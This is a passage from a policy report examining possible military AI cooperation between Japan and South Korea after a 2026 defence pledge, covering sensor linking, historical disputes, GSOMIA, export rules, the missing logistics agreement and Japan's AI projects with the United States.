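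Linked systems would let the two militaries' equipment exchange detections automatically within seconds, as it already does for missile warnings through the United States. A South Korean drone that spotted a suspicious boat could send its position and the model's confidence to a Japanese patrol aircraft. This would require common message formats, matching clocks and maps, secure connections, and rules on who may act on an alert. Each side would continually reveal what it can detect and where, but it would also see beyond the range of its own sensors and could compare two independent sightings of the same object.

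### An illustrative example with two sensors

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a South Korean and a Japanese sensor watch the same stretch of sea, divided into small patches. When a patch contains a boat, the South Korean sensor detects it 70% of the time and the Japanese one 60%. When a patch is empty, each sensor raises a false alarm 2% of the time. Suppose also that in either case the sensors are independent, meaning that one sensor's result has no bearing on the other's.

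If the system sends an alert when either sensor fires, it misses a boat only when both sensors miss it. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the system detects 88% of boats. Both sensors stay silent over an empty patch with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so the false alarm rate is about 4%. If the system requires both sensors to fire, it detects 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of boats, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%.

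The table applies these rates to 10 patches with a boat and 10,000 empty ones. The numbers of boats are averages.

| Rule for sending an alert | Boats detected | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean sensor alone | 7 of 10 | 200 | 3% |
| Japanese sensor alone | 6 of 10 | 200 | 3% |
| Either sensor fires | 8.8 of 10 | 396 | 2% |
| Both sensors fire | 4.2 of 10 | 4 | 51% |

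The better rule depends on the task. A rescue service would probably accept 396 false alarms to find more boats, at least if someone could check each alert quickly on a screen. A navy with one ship to send would prefer the second rule, under which about half the alerts are real. Neither country can choose between these rules with only its own sensor.

Assuming independence makes both rules look better than they may be at sea. Suppose that half the days are foggy, and that the sensors detect 95% and 90% of boats on clear days but 45% and 30% on foggy days. Their averages are still 70% and 60%. Together they detect 99.5% of boats on clear days, when either sensor alone would nearly be enough, but only 61.5% in fog. The average is about 80%, rather than the 88% that independence would give. In the worst case, the Japanese sensor detects only boats that the South Korean one also detects, so adding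 it does not raise detection at all.

Both sensors can also raise false alarms at the same time. If the same breaking waves trigger both every time, requiring detections from both leaves 200 false alarms, not 4. An officer who believed the lower figure would trust the alerts far too much.

Pooling training data can make it less useful for the two navies to link their systems. Each model may improve with the shared data, but the two models will also tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing their results will catch fewer errors. Sensors of different types in different places are more likely to fail at different times, so the differences that make data hard to share can make linked systems more useful. Measuring the gain would require testing both sensors together in good and bad weather.

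### Whether the United States or domestic firms offer more

The main doubt about joint work is that each country may already have better partners. The United States has a larger defence research budget than either, and both militaries have to operate with American forces anyway. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *The Future of U.S.-South Korea Defense Industry Cooperation on AI and Cybersecurity*, South Korea must preserve its ability to work smoothly with the American alliance while it builds up its own strength. Fitting South Korean systems to Japanese ones would take engineers' time away from fitting them to American ones.

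Both governments also want to support their own industries. Robson and Kusumoto (2026) reported that Japan's white paper calls for closer work with technology companies and startups and for a stronger domestic defense industry. South Korean and Japanese firms compete for some of the same export orders, including frigates, so each side has reason to keep its best software from the other.

Supporters can reply that Japan and South Korea can offer each other data that would be hard to buy elsewhere. An American company can sell either navy a good model, but it may not have years of recordings from the waters that navy patrols. A domestic firm cannot put a radar on the other country's coast. The United States collects its own data in the region and could share some, but it also wants its allies to rely more on themselves, as the Korea Economic Institute points out. If American help becomes less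 certain, a second source of information is worth more. Working with the United States can even make joint work between Japan and South Korea easier, since two militaries that use American message formats have less to convert.

This reply is convincing for shared data and linked sensors, where location matters. It is much less convincing for joint research, because American partners will usually have more funding, and Japanese and South Korean firms may compete with each other. Common test methods are the easiest to justify because they are cheap and neither country would have to give up an American project or a domestic supplier to adopt them.

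## Objections to closer military ties, and events since June 2026

Many South Koreans object to their officers working regularly with Japan's Self-Defense Forces, however much money it might save. Even a common method for testing AI would require such contact. Because the objection is to Japan as a partner, it can apply to a shared rescue model as well as to a weapon.

### Japan's colonial past

Opponents of military ties argue that South Korea should not help Japan become a stronger military power until Japan has fully faced what it did with its military power before 1945. They want Japanese politicians and schoolbooks to consistently acknowledge forced labour and wartime sexual slavery, and they want compensation that the victims accept. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, one of South Korea's largest civic groups, opposed GSOMIA in 2016. Lee Jae Myung, then a city mayor, wrote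 that year that Japan was still a hostile state in military terms. In 2022, as opposition leader, he warned that the Rising Sun flag might one day fly over the peninsula again. Japan's imperial forces used that flag, and the Self-Defense Forces' ships still fly a version of it.

Japanese governments reply that the 1965 agreement settled all claims and that Japan has already apologised, most famously in 1995, when Prime Minister Tomiichi Murayama offered a "heartfelt apology" for colonial rule and aggression. They also point to a 2015 agreement under which Japan paid one billion yen to a foundation for the surviving women. South Korea's next president closed the foundation, which many Japanese took as proof that Seoul reopens settled disputes.

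The critics have a stronger case against Japan's present leaders. Japanese prime ministers stopped apologising to Asian victims of the war in 2013, according to *Japan's defense chief visits shrine neighbors see as symbol of Japanese militarism* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times. Takaichi has denied that Japan coerced Korean labourers and the women whom its troops held as sex slaves. She has said her generation bears no responsibility for Japan's past actions and that she does not intend to apologise.

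As president, Lee still holds historical grievances against Japan but no longer treats them as a reason to refuse cooperation. His government protests about them when it sees cause to, while working with Japan on security.

### Dokdo

South Korea controls Dokdo, a group of islets between the two countries, and keeps police there. Japan also claims the islets, which it calls Takeshima. It formally incorporated them in 1905, the same year it took control of Korea's foreign relations, so many Koreans see the claim as a remnant of colonisation. Critics ask why South Korea should share military information with a defence ministry that has claimed South Korean territory in its white paper every year since 2005.

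Japan replies that it had established its title to the islets long before 1905, and has proposed taking the matter to the International Court of Justice. South Korea refuses because, in its view, there is no dispute for a court to settle. Each government protests on predictable occasions, such as the publication of the white paper, and other business continues. The dispute is more likely to disrupt that business when a military flight or exercise takes place near the islets. It could also complicate an AI project at sea, because linked systems need a common map and the two governments disagree about who owns the islets and what to call them.

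### Fewer limits on Japan's forces

In December 2022 Japan decided to acquire missiles that could hit bases in another country, which it calls a counterstrike capability. North Korea is one of the most likely targets. South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula, and the South Korean government responded that Japan would need its consent before striking there. A Japanese official told reporters that Japan would decide for itself.

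Of the three South Korean objections, this one concerns AI most directly. A model that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite photographs could help South Korea warn its population, but it could also help Japan choose where to strike. The ministries could agree to use the model only for warning, but South Korea would struggle to check whether Japan kept to that limit, because copying a model is easy and leaves little trace.

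Japan's government says that its forces remain strictly defensive and that it needs longer-range weapons because North Korea and China have built so many missiles. South Korea's government has answered its critics mainly by keeping the cooperation narrow. When Japan again asked for an ACSA in June 2026, Seoul said the pact was "not under review", according to Herald Economy's *Air force, navy and AI cooperation to expand*.

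### South Korean opinion polls

In a Gallup Korea poll in November 2016, shortly before South Korea signed GSOMIA, 59% chose the position that South Korea should not strengthen military cooperation with a Japan that had not reflected on its past, and 31% chose the position that it should strengthen it for the sake of security. In 2023 a joint poll by the East Asia Institute in Seoul and Genron NPO in Tokyo found that about 60% of South Koreans supported stronger military cooperation among South Korea, Japan and the United States. Only 29% had a good impression of Japan, though that figure rose to about 42% a year later.

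Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but the questions also differed. Gallup Korea's wording reminded people of Japan's past, while the 2023 question included the United States, which South Koreans trust much more. Many people who would accept three-way cooperation might still oppose an agreement with Japan alone, such as the AI pledge. Both polls predate the present governments, and neither asked about AI.

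### China and North Korea

China's government objects to security cooperation among the United States, Japan and South Korea, arguing that no country should seek its own security at others' expense. It also cites Japan's past. When Japanese ministers visited a war shrine in August 2026, China accused Japan of trying to rearm as a militarist power in the name of security, according to *“안보 명목의 군국주의 안 돼”* (2026), a report in the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun.

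South Korea can reply that the joint statements do not mention China, though Koizumi's own remarks weaken that answer. It also has reason to fear Chinese retaliation. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence battery, China cut group tourism to the country and shut many shops owned by Lotte, which had supplied the land. An AI project to track Chinese ships would invite a similar response, but one to find people in the water probably would not.

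In June 2024, after a military exercise by the United States, Japan and South Korea, North Korea's foreign ministry said relations among the three countries had become an "Asian version of NATO". The three governments call their exercises defensive. Unlike NATO's members, however, Japan and South Korea have not promised to help defend each other. North Korea and Russia did promise each other military assistance in war, in a treaty they signed in June 2024.

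Some South Korean critics also argue that closer ties with Japan may push North Korea, China and Russia closer together and leave South Korea less safe. The evidence for this is mixed. North Korea's partnership with Russia grew mainly because Russia needed shells and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, and an exchange of views on AI is unlikely to affect it much. The argument would be stronger if Japan and South Korea linked their radars or developed a weapon together.

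### The 2018 radar dispute

On 20 December 2018 a South Korean destroyer was searching for a North Korean fishing boat in distress when a Japanese P-1 patrol aircraft flew near it. Japan accused the ship of aiming its fire-control radar at the aircraft, as Asia Economy's *Defense Minister* recounts. Unlike search radar, which sweeps a wide area, fire-control radar follows one target closely enough to guide a gun or missile, so an aircrew that detects its beam has to consider that the ship may be about to shoot.

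South Korea denied aiming the radar at the plane and said the plane had flown dangerously low over a ship on a rescue mission. Both ministries published videos, and neither changed its account. In January 2019 Japan ended the talks on the incident.

The dispute was hard to settle because each military accused the other of endangering its people, and neither ministry could accept the other's account without blaming its own crew. A trade dispute and the court rulings on forced labour were also worsening relations, and later in 2019 South Korea came close to ending GSOMIA.

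Japan and South Korea continued to cooperate through the United States. In February 2022 the three countries' defence ministers discussed North Korean missile tests by telephone and agreed to respond together, Yang reported. But direct contact between the two recovered slowly. In June 2023 their ministers agreed to start working-level talks on the radar dispute, and a year later they agreed on measures to prevent another incident, though not on what had happened in the first one.

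In July 2024 South Korea's defence minister, Shin Won-sik, visited Japan's defence ministry, the first South Korean minister to do so in 15 years. He and his counterpart, Minoru Kihara, welcomed the resumption of defence talks and senior officers' exchanges that month, according to *Japan-ROK Defense Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2024). The Korea Times (2024) reported that they also agreed to draw up an annual plan for exchanges and to resume their joint search and rescue exercise.

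The two navies started that exercise, SAREX, in 1999, held it in 2017 and then not again until 7 June 2026. The radar dispute took almost five and a half years to settle, and the navies then took two more years to hold a humanitarian exercise that both governments wanted. South Korea's martial law crisis accounts for some of that two-year delay, and the next quarrel apparently does too.

### The refuelling dispute

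In November 2025, South Korea's Black Eagles display team needed to refuel in Japan on the way to an air show in Dubai. Bernama reported that Japan refused because one of the team's aircraft had flown over Dokdo, on a flight South Korea considered routine. The team did not go to Dubai. South Korea then withdrew its military band from a Self-Defense Forces music festival and postponed a search-and-rescue exercise (SAREX) planned for that month, according to press reports at the time.

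Ahn and Koizumi agreed by telephone in December to settle the matter, and in January 2026 the Black Eagles refuelled at Naha air base in Okinawa on their way to Saudi Arabia. It was the first time Japan had given the team such support, according to Adnkronos' *Japan, S. Korea Defense Chiefs Pledge Efforts to Enhance Exchanges* (2026), a Jiji Press report. Neither government changed its position on Dokdo.

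The two ministries took about two months to repair relations, and the Yokosuka agreement on SAREX and AI talks followed in the same month as the stop at Naha. On 27 June, the day before they repeated the AI pledge, Ahn took Koizumi to the Black Eagles' base. This recovery is the best evidence that the ministries can contain a quarrel, though the quarrel was small and both ministers had reason to end it before Ahn's visit to Yokosuka.

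### Koizumi's visit to Yasukuni

Yasukuni Shrine in Tokyo commemorates Japan's war dead, including 14 men whom an international tribunal tried as Class A war criminals for planning and leading the war. South Korea and China regard visits by Japanese leaders as a sign that those leaders feel no remorse. Koizumi prayed there on 15 August 2026, the anniversary of Japan's surrender and seven weeks after his visit to Seoul. He had often gone on that date, but this time he went as defence minister. He did not comment to journalists at the shrine.

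South Korea's foreign ministry deplored visits and offerings by "responsible Japanese leaders" and said that facing history was an important foundation for relations based on trust. Kim Hak-jo, head of the South Korean defence ministry's international policy bureau, summoned Japan's defence attaché, Takeshi Nagayoshi, and protested strongly against Koizumi's visit, according to The Korea Times' *Korea denounces Japanese officials' visits to Yasukuni Shrine* (2026).

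Both leaders tried to limit the damage. Japanese media had reported that Takaichi would stay away from the shrine, partly to keep good relations with Seoul. She prayed from 500 metres away instead, but dropped the word "remorse", according to a Seoul Shinmun headline. Lee spoke of sincerity that day but said he hoped to open "a new 60 years" with Japan's government, a reference to the six decades since the 1965 treaty.

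Three days later Koizumi called cooperation with the United States and South Korea "critical" for security. CNA's *Japan defence minister says US, South Korea cooperation 'critical' for security* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump had just scaled down American exercises with South Korea, praised his relationship with Kim Jong Un and criticised Seoul for not helping in the war against Iran. This gave Japan a new reason to maintain close ties with South Korea.

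Koizumi nevertheless stayed away from the Seoul Defense Dialogue of 7 to 9 September, which Nakatani had attended the year before. The press, and possibly South Korean officials, had widely expected him to attend. The Korea Herald's *Japan's defense minister to skip annual security dialogue in Seoul* (2026) said the shrine visit may have affected his decision but that the exact reason was unclear. Herald Economy's *고이즈미 日방위상 서울안보대화 불참* (2026) attributed his absence to the visit and reported that South Korea's ministry had invited Japan.

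### Defence contacts after the visit

The two defence ministries had at least four publicly reported contacts between the shrine visit and early December, counting the protest.

| Date in 2026 | Contact | AI in the public record? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August, Seoul | Kim Hak-jo summons Japan's defence attaché | No |
| 8 September, Seoul | Vice-ministers Lee Doo-hee and Atsushi Ando meet during the Seoul Defense Dialogue | No, in either country's account |
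| 15 September, video call | Ahn and Koizumi | No, in South Korea's account |
| 8–9 October, Tokyo | Lee Doo-hee calls on Koizumi and holds talks with Ando | Yes, for the talks with Ando |

Ando met Lee Doo-hee 24 days after the shrine visit, and neither ministry's account of the meeting mentions the shrine. The South Korean ministry said they agreed to keep communicating and to develop exchanges based on "mutual understanding and trust", according to a Yonhap report in The Korea Herald, *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026). The shorter account from Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Vice Minister Ando’s Participation in the Seoul Defense Dialogue (Overview)* (2026), says they exchanged views on regional security and defence cooperation and agreed to continue coordinating with the United States.

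A week later Ahn and Koizumi spoke by video. Ahn reaffirmed the trust the two countries had built during his tenure and offered condolences for an earthquake in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense chiefs of S. Korea, Japan agree on defense cooperation* (2026). His remarks sound like a farewell, and Lee approved his successor, Kang Shin-chul, seven days later. Lee approved new finance and land ministers at the same time, so there is little reason to connect Ahn's departure with Japan.

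The summaries of the May meetings had not mentioned AI, so the silence about it in September does not necessarily mean that the subject had become awkward.

The October meeting is stronger evidence because the South Korean ministry chose to mention AI only eight weeks after it had summoned the attaché. According to The Korea Herald, Lee Doo-hee travelled at Ando's invitation and paid a courtesy call on Koizumi, whose visit Lee's ministry had protested against. Lee had represented South Korea in the May and September talks, which gave the work some continuity when his minister changed.

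There seems to be no public record of a meeting or call between Kang and Koizumi by early December 2026. Kang held talks with his counterparts from Singapore and Vietnam on 29 October, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korean defense chief agrees to expand defense cooperation with Singapore, Vietnam* (2026). Japanese defence officials met American and Southeast Asian ones at about the same time, as the headline of *ASEAN, Japan, U.S. Defense Officials Discuss Security Issues* (2026) indicates. Neither report points to a meeting between Kang and Koizumi. Ten weeks without one is not unusual for a new minister, but Ahn and Koizumi had met within two weeks of Koizumi's appointment. The yearly visits agreed in Yokosuka will be a better test of contact between the ministers, since Kang or Koizumi would have to make one in 2027.

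### Why the later quarrels did less damage

Direct defence ties took more than five years to recover from the 2018 radar dispute and about two months to recover from the refuelling dispute. After the shrine visit, ties at the vice-ministerial level recovered in under a month. The recovery times differed partly because agreeing on what happened in 2018 would have required one military to admit fault, whereas nobody disputed what Koizumi did at Yasukuni, so South Korea could protest in the usual way and resume normal dealings.

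Political conditions had also changed. In 2018 and 2019 neither government gained much at home by giving way, but by 2026 Lee and Takaichi had both put effort into regular summits, and American policy had given them more reason to rely on each other. An election or a change of policy in Washington could end these conditions, so three quarrels are not enough to establish that the ministries have learned to keep cooperating in general. Another dangerous encounter between a ship and an aircraft would be a harder test than anything since 2018, even with the measures the ministers agreed on in 2024.

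The later quarrels also interrupted little that either military depended on. Postponing a meeting about AI by two months does almost no harm. If the two countries had linked their radars, a government could suspend the link during a quarrel, and both would lose warning information when tension was high. A quarrel would disrupt common test methods and pooled rescue footage less, if each ministry kept a complete copy that it could use alone.

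## The view that the pledge is mostly symbolic, and what the two militaries may share

The AI pledge survived the quarrels of summer 2026 partly because neither military depended on it. A sceptic can use the same fact to criticise the pledge, since a promise that takes no effort to keep may have little value.

### The sceptics' case and the reply

Few analysts have written about the AI pledge itself, so the doubts come mainly from reporting on the Seoul meeting as a whole. Jeon (2026), in *S. Korea-Japan defense ties deepen, but ACSA gap persists*, described the two governments as widening practical cooperation while South Korea clearly refused to go as far as an ACSA, the agreement on military supplies that Japan wants. Yonhap had already interpreted the aerobatic exchanges and rescue drills as a sign of a preference for non-combat activities. On this view, the ministers could announce AI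 talks because the talks, like visits by display pilots, committed them to very little. They gave the talks no money, and their statement left out the agreements on supplies and military technology that close partners usually have.

Ahn gave an indirect reply in Seoul, where he compared the relationship to a path that forms because people keep walking along it, Yu reported. Officials who meet regularly learn how the other ministry protects secrets, who can approve a request and whether it keeps its promises, all of which each navy would need to know before handing over sonar recordings.

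The history of GSOMIA partly supports Ahn. In 2012 the two governments were about to sign an agreement on secret military information, but the signing collapsed after news of the plan got out. In 2014 they settled for passing information through the United States, which The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Committee Chairman Min Hong-cheol* describes as a response to public opposition to direct exchanges. They signed GSOMIA in 2016. A smaller arrangement did come before a larger one, but North Korea also tested two nuclear weapons that year, and Washington backed the pact. Either may have mattered more than any trust built since 2014.

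The rescue exercises that the two navies held from 1999 are a less encouraging precedent. They did not prevent the radar dispute of 2018 or lead to an agreement on supplies.

Three-way cooperation with the United States has done better. In *The Quiet Progress of Military Cooperation between South Korea and Japan*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, Jung Jae Kwon recalled that observers doubted in 2023 whether the three countries' commitments would last. Their joint exercise, Freedom Edge, has continued after the leaders who started it left office in all three countries. The fourth edition took place in September 2026, a month after the Yasukuni visit, without noticeable opposition in South Korea. This is good evidence that quiet military cooperation can last and expand. But American participation makes Freedom Edge easier to justify in Seoul, and the AI talks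 between the two defence ministries don't have that advantage.

Even if the talks do build trust, the two militaries will need a lawful way to exchange something more sensitive than presentations.

### GSOMIA

GSOMIA, the General Security of Military Information Agreement, sets rules for protecting secrets but does not oblige either country to share any. The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Military Information*, covers classified defence information in any form, including electronic files and "equipment or technology". This could include labelled sonar recordings, computer code or the weights of a trained model, if the supplying government has classified them. Sharing unclassified material, such as ordinary footage of a life raft, would not require GSOMIA.

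Some of the rules suit paper better than AI. Documents must travel in two sealed envelopes, for example, and a recipient that no longer needs the information must return it or destroy it so that nobody can reconstruct it. Deleting a recording does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, which could be expensive. The recipient must also put security markings on any media that contain the other side's information, but the text does not specify whether a model "contains" its training data. The two ministries could answer such questions in a supplementary arrangement, which Article 5 allows them to make without a new treaty.

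Two of the other restrictions would matter more in practice:

- The recipient may use the information only for the purpose for which the other side provided it, unless that side agrees in writing to another use. South Korea could therefore bind Japan to use photographs of missile launchers for warning alone. Officials may visit each other's facilities to see how they protect the information, but such visits would probably not make that limit much easier to check.
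- The recipient may not release the information to a company from a third country without written approval. If South Korea's ministry wanted an American AI company to train a model on Japanese recordings, it would have to ask Tokyo first. Domestic contractors need security clearances and regular inspections.

GSOMIA is in force, though South Korea nearly ended it in 2019. That July, Japan restricted exports of chemicals that South Korean companies used to make semiconductors, and Seoul believed the real cause was the dispute over forced labour. In August, Seoul announced that it would leave the pact. An unnamed presidential official said Japan had brought historical issues into security, according to Shephard Media's *South Korea to scrap military intel-sharing pact with Japan*. In November, after strong American pressure, Seoul suspended its decision just before the pact was due to expire,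 according to Levant News' *Seoul decides to keep Japanese military intelligence pact*. It did not move to restore the pact fully until March 2023, according to The Sun Malaysia's *South Korea moves to ‘normalise’ military pact with Japan*.

The agreement renews automatically every November unless one side gives 90 days' notice, so the deadline for withdrawing falls each August. In 2026 it came little more than a week after Koizumi prayed at Yasukuni, and neither side appears to have given notice. If either government does withdraw, the information already exchanged will remain protected, but a joint project that needed new recordings would stop receiving them.

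### Information that passes through the United States

The *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement Concerning the Nuclear and Missile Threats* (2014) lets South Korea and Japan exchange secrets indirectly. One defence ministry gives the information to the Pentagon, which assigns an American security classification and passes it to the other ministry. The arrangement relies on the protection agreements that each country already had with the United States. It is not legally binding and remains in operation until a participant withdraws.

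The arrangement covers only North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, so it is much narrower than GSOMIA and would not cover recordings of a Chinese submarine. It would cover photographs of a North Korean launcher used as training data, and perhaps a model that recognises launchers, because it applies to information in any form.

A faster system carries warnings of North Korean missile launches. The leaders of the three countries announced in November 2022 that they intended to share such data in real time, and the system began operating in December 2023. It is the closest thing the two militaries have to linked sensors, but its data would be of limited use for training a model to detect missiles. The data describe where an object took off, how it is moving and where it may land, after a radar system has already identified it. Training a detection model also requires the raw radar signals,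 including clutter and false alarms, so that the model can learn to tell a missile from everything else. Past tracks might help engineers train a model to predict where a missile will land, if all three governments agreed to that use.

### Japan's new export rules

GSOMIA protects secrets that the two countries have shared, while Japan's export rules determine whether military equipment and know-how may leave the country. Japan loosened those rules on 21 April 2026. Until then, it could export finished military products only for rescue, transport, warning, surveillance or minesweeping, with some exceptions, such as products made under a foreign licence. It may now, in principle, export any finished military product, from radars to submarines, after reviewing each case.

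Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* allows equipment that cannot kill, wound or destroy to go to any recipient that cooperates with Japan on security. Finished weapons may go only to countries whose treaty with Japan on transfers of defence equipment and technology obliges them to use what they receive consistently with the United Nations Charter. In April 2026 Japan had such treaties with 17 countries, including the United States, Australia, the Philippines, Mongolia and Bangladesh, but not with South Korea.

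Under the new rules, Japan could sell South Korea an unarmed patrol drone or a surveillance radar, but not a missile or an armed drone. It could also supply parts and repairs.

The treaty condition does not apply to what Japan transfers to its partner in joint development or production. The *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles* (2014), issued by Japan's National Security Council and amended in April 2026, count both joint research and technical information for feasibility studies as joint development. On paper, Japanese and South Korean engineers could therefore start joint research on military AI, even for a weapon, before their governments signed a treaty.

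The guidelines do not mention AI or software, so officials would have to decide how to classify a trained model. The definition of military technology covers know-how for designing, making or using arms. A model that steers a missile would almost certainly fall under it, but one that predicts when a truck needs new brakes might not. In that case, only the ordinary export controls on civilian technology would apply. These controls are now less of an obstacle because Japan restored South Korea to its list of trusted trading partners in 2023.

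A permitted transfer would still take time. Japan's National Security Council or its board of officials reviews most kinds of transfer that the government has never approved before, and a military AI model for South Korea would probably be among them. South Korea would apply its own export controls to anything it sent to Japan.

Under its National Security Council's *Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2014), Japan also generally requires the recipient's government to get consent before passing the technology on or using it for something else. This rule could cause trouble over a shared model. South Korea is a large arms exporter, and if one of its companies wanted to put a jointly trained model into drones for Poland, Seoul would need Tokyo's consent. Japan now hopes to export more weapons itself, so it might be deciding whether to help a competitor.

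Koizumi has shown more ambition elsewhere. In May 2026 Japan and the Philippines issued a separate statement on defence equipment, in which he stressed Japan's "clear intention" to deepen the partnership, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Statement by the Defense Ministers of Japan and the Philippines* (2026). In his Seoul remarks, he gave military AI cooperation one clause and did not mention a treaty.

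### American-made technology

The United States can also limit what the two militaries share, because both use a lot of American equipment. Both fly F-35 fighters and sail destroyers with the American Aegis combat system, which combines radars, computers and missiles. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, an owner needs permission from the US State Department before giving such equipment, its software or its technical data to another country. The controls can still apply after a foreign company builds an American component into its own larger system. Separate American rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips.

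For AI, the difficult cases are recordings made with American equipment. Raw signals from an Aegis radar could let an engineer work out how the radar performs, and the purchase agreement or American secrecy rules may forbid the owner to share them. A model trained on those signals could raise the same problem. A photograph of a fishing boat is a simpler case, because it does not become American property just by being taken with an American camera. Before the two countries pooled sensitive recordings, lawyers in both ministries would need to trace which sensor produced each one and on what terms their country had bought that sensor.

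Washington would often have reason to agree, because it wants its two allies to work together and both already have the equipment. Its controls would probably delay a project or involve American officials more often than they would stop it. Japan and South Korea could avoid most of the delay by starting with domestically made sensors or commercial cameras.

### What the rules allow now

The table applies these rules to six things one military might give the other. The last column is an interpretation, because neither government has published a ruling on such a case.

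| Item | Main rules | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified footage of life rafts | Ordinary export controls | Either side could share it with little paperwork |
| Secret recordings of a submarine | GSOMIA, and American rules if they reveal how American equipment works | Either side could share them for an agreed purpose |
| Secret photographs of a North Korean launcher | GSOMIA or the 2014 arrangement | Either side could send them directly or through the Pentagon |
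| A Japanese model for an unarmed patrol drone | Japan's export rules, and GSOMIA if it is secret | Japan could approve it without a treaty |
| Japanese software that aims a missile | Japan's export rules and GSOMIA | Japan could probably share it only in joint development, unless the two sign a treaty |
| A finished Japanese armed drone | Japan's export rules | Japan could not export it without a treaty |

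The law therefore allows far more than the ministers promised. Under the present rules, the two militaries could agree on common test methods, pool rescue footage and probably begin joint research. This weakens the sceptics' point about missing agreements, because the early stages of AI work would not need most of them. It also means that if officials have found no project after more than a year, a legal ban is unlikely to be the main reason.

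### The missing agreement on supplies

An Acquisition and Cross-Servicing Agreement (ACSA) can cover ammunition as well as fuel, food and transport. Japan has ACSAs with the United States, Australia, Britain and India, among others. It discussed one with South Korea in 2012, under President Lee Myung-bak, but the governments failed to agree amid a fierce public reaction. According to Park, South Koreans feared that the agreement could lead to Japan's Self-Defense Forces entering Korean territory.

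Japan renewed the request in 2026. Ahn said at the end of May, during the security conference in Singapore, that he and Koizumi had discussed an agreement. He added that it would need the understanding of both countries' citizens and still required caution, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea, Japan discuss military-logistics support deal, Seoul says* (2026).

President Lee Jae Myung went further on 8 June, at a press conference marking his first year in office. He acknowledged publicly for the first time that an ACSA was necessary in practical terms, according to *S. Korean President Mentions Need for ACSA with Japan*, a Jiji Press report. But he had told Takaichi, whom he hosted in his home town of Andong on 19 May, that public feeling in South Korea made one difficult to conclude. Asia News Network's *South Korea President Lee calls for fundamental fixes after ballot fiasco*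 reports that he also said military cooperation would face limits unless Japan offered a "sincere" apology for its colonial rule.

Lee had postponed the agreement without rejecting it. Zhan (2026) made the same point in *Asian countries must never pave way for revival of Japanese neo-militarism*, an opinion article in China's state-run Global Times, and warned that Seoul might still give in to pressure from Washington, Tokyo and South Korean conservatives. Lee's condition will be hard to meet while Takaichi is prime minister, because she has said she does not intend to apologise.

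Nearly three weeks later, the Seoul statement did not mention an ACSA. Yu's sources said it was not formally on the agenda but Japan might have raised it. Jeon reported the next day that Japan had done so, citing the security situation on the peninsula and in the wider region.

The two militaries can still work on AI without an ACSA, which concerns supplies. Their engineers don't need one to compare test results, and the Black Eagles were even able to refuel at Naha in January 2026 without one. South Korea's president considers an ACSA useful but will not sign one for political reasons. A useful AI project could also be blocked if the public saw it as bringing Japanese forces closer to Korean soil.

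That limit could change. Chatham House (2025) judged that great-power rivalry and alliance commitments were likely to constrain South Korea's security role beyond the peninsula more than domestic political preferences would. If so, a change in American policy might alter Seoul's position faster than a change in public opinion would.

### Japan's AI projects with the United States

Japan has gone from a general statement to a military AI project before. In December 2022 its defence ministry and the Pentagon issued a joint statement on cooperation for Japan's next fighter aircraft. On 22 December 2023 they signed an arrangement for joint research called Overwhelming Response through Collaborative Autonomy. The US Air Force's *Japan MoD, US DoD sign joint agreement for AI, UAS research* describes the arrangement as a direct result of the 2022 statement. The researchers are to develop AI for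 drones that would accompany the fighter, which Kadidal and Kumar (2023) described as a "loyal wingman" role.

On 22 September 2025, two weeks after Ahn and Nakatani first agreed to explore cooperation on AI, Japan and the United States added a second project, called SAMURAI, for Strategic Advancement of Mutual Runtime Assurance Artificial Intelligence, according to the US Air Force's *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety* (2025). Runtime assurance means checking an AI system while it is working. FlightGlobal explains that a separate safety program runs alongside the main AI and can switch a drone to a trusted fallback mode if the AI behaves dangerously. For instance, if the AI steered the drone too close to a crewed aircraft, the safety program could put the drone on a simple course away from it.

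Both projects have a name, a signed arrangement, a defined technical problem and a particular kind of aircraft that the results are meant for. The pledge between Japan and South Korea has none of these. The difference in funding is harder to judge, because FlightGlobal's report on SAMURAI gives neither a budget nor an end date. The lack of a published sum does not by itself make a project symbolic.

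A comparison outside AI also supports this view. On 30 May 2026, the day he met Ahn in Singapore, Koizumi also met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. The two welcomed a framework under which Japan, the United States and Australia would share information for a networked air and missile defence. They named its future operation TRISHIP, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (2026). They also wanted cooperation with South Korea to focus on "concrete outcomes", but announced no comparable framework for it.

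Japan and the United States signed an AI project about a year after their statement on the fighter. Almost fifteen months after Ahn and Nakatani's agreement, Japan and South Korea had announced no project. The comparison is a little unfair, because Japan and the United States have been allies for more than seventy years, already had a treaty on transferring military technology, and were adding AI research to a fighter programme that Japan had decided to pay for anyway. Japanese and South Korean officials have no joint programme to build on, so they would first have to agree on a problem to solve.

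## Limits on military AI and human control of weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, and some scholars, think governments should decide what military AI may not do before their armed forces work on it together. Above all, they want human control, meaning that people make or can overrule decisions to use force. Ahn and Koizumi did not address this in their joint statement. The two paragraphs that mention AI set no limits on it, nor does the sentence Park quoted from the South Korean ministry's release.

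### The case for settling limits first

The simplest worry is that a model will pick out the wrong target. A war would produce many conditions missing from its training data, and an enemy could create some of them on purpose by disguising its boats as trawlers. Pooling data adds another difficulty because each navy would rely partly on recordings it did not make and may not be allowed to inspect in full.

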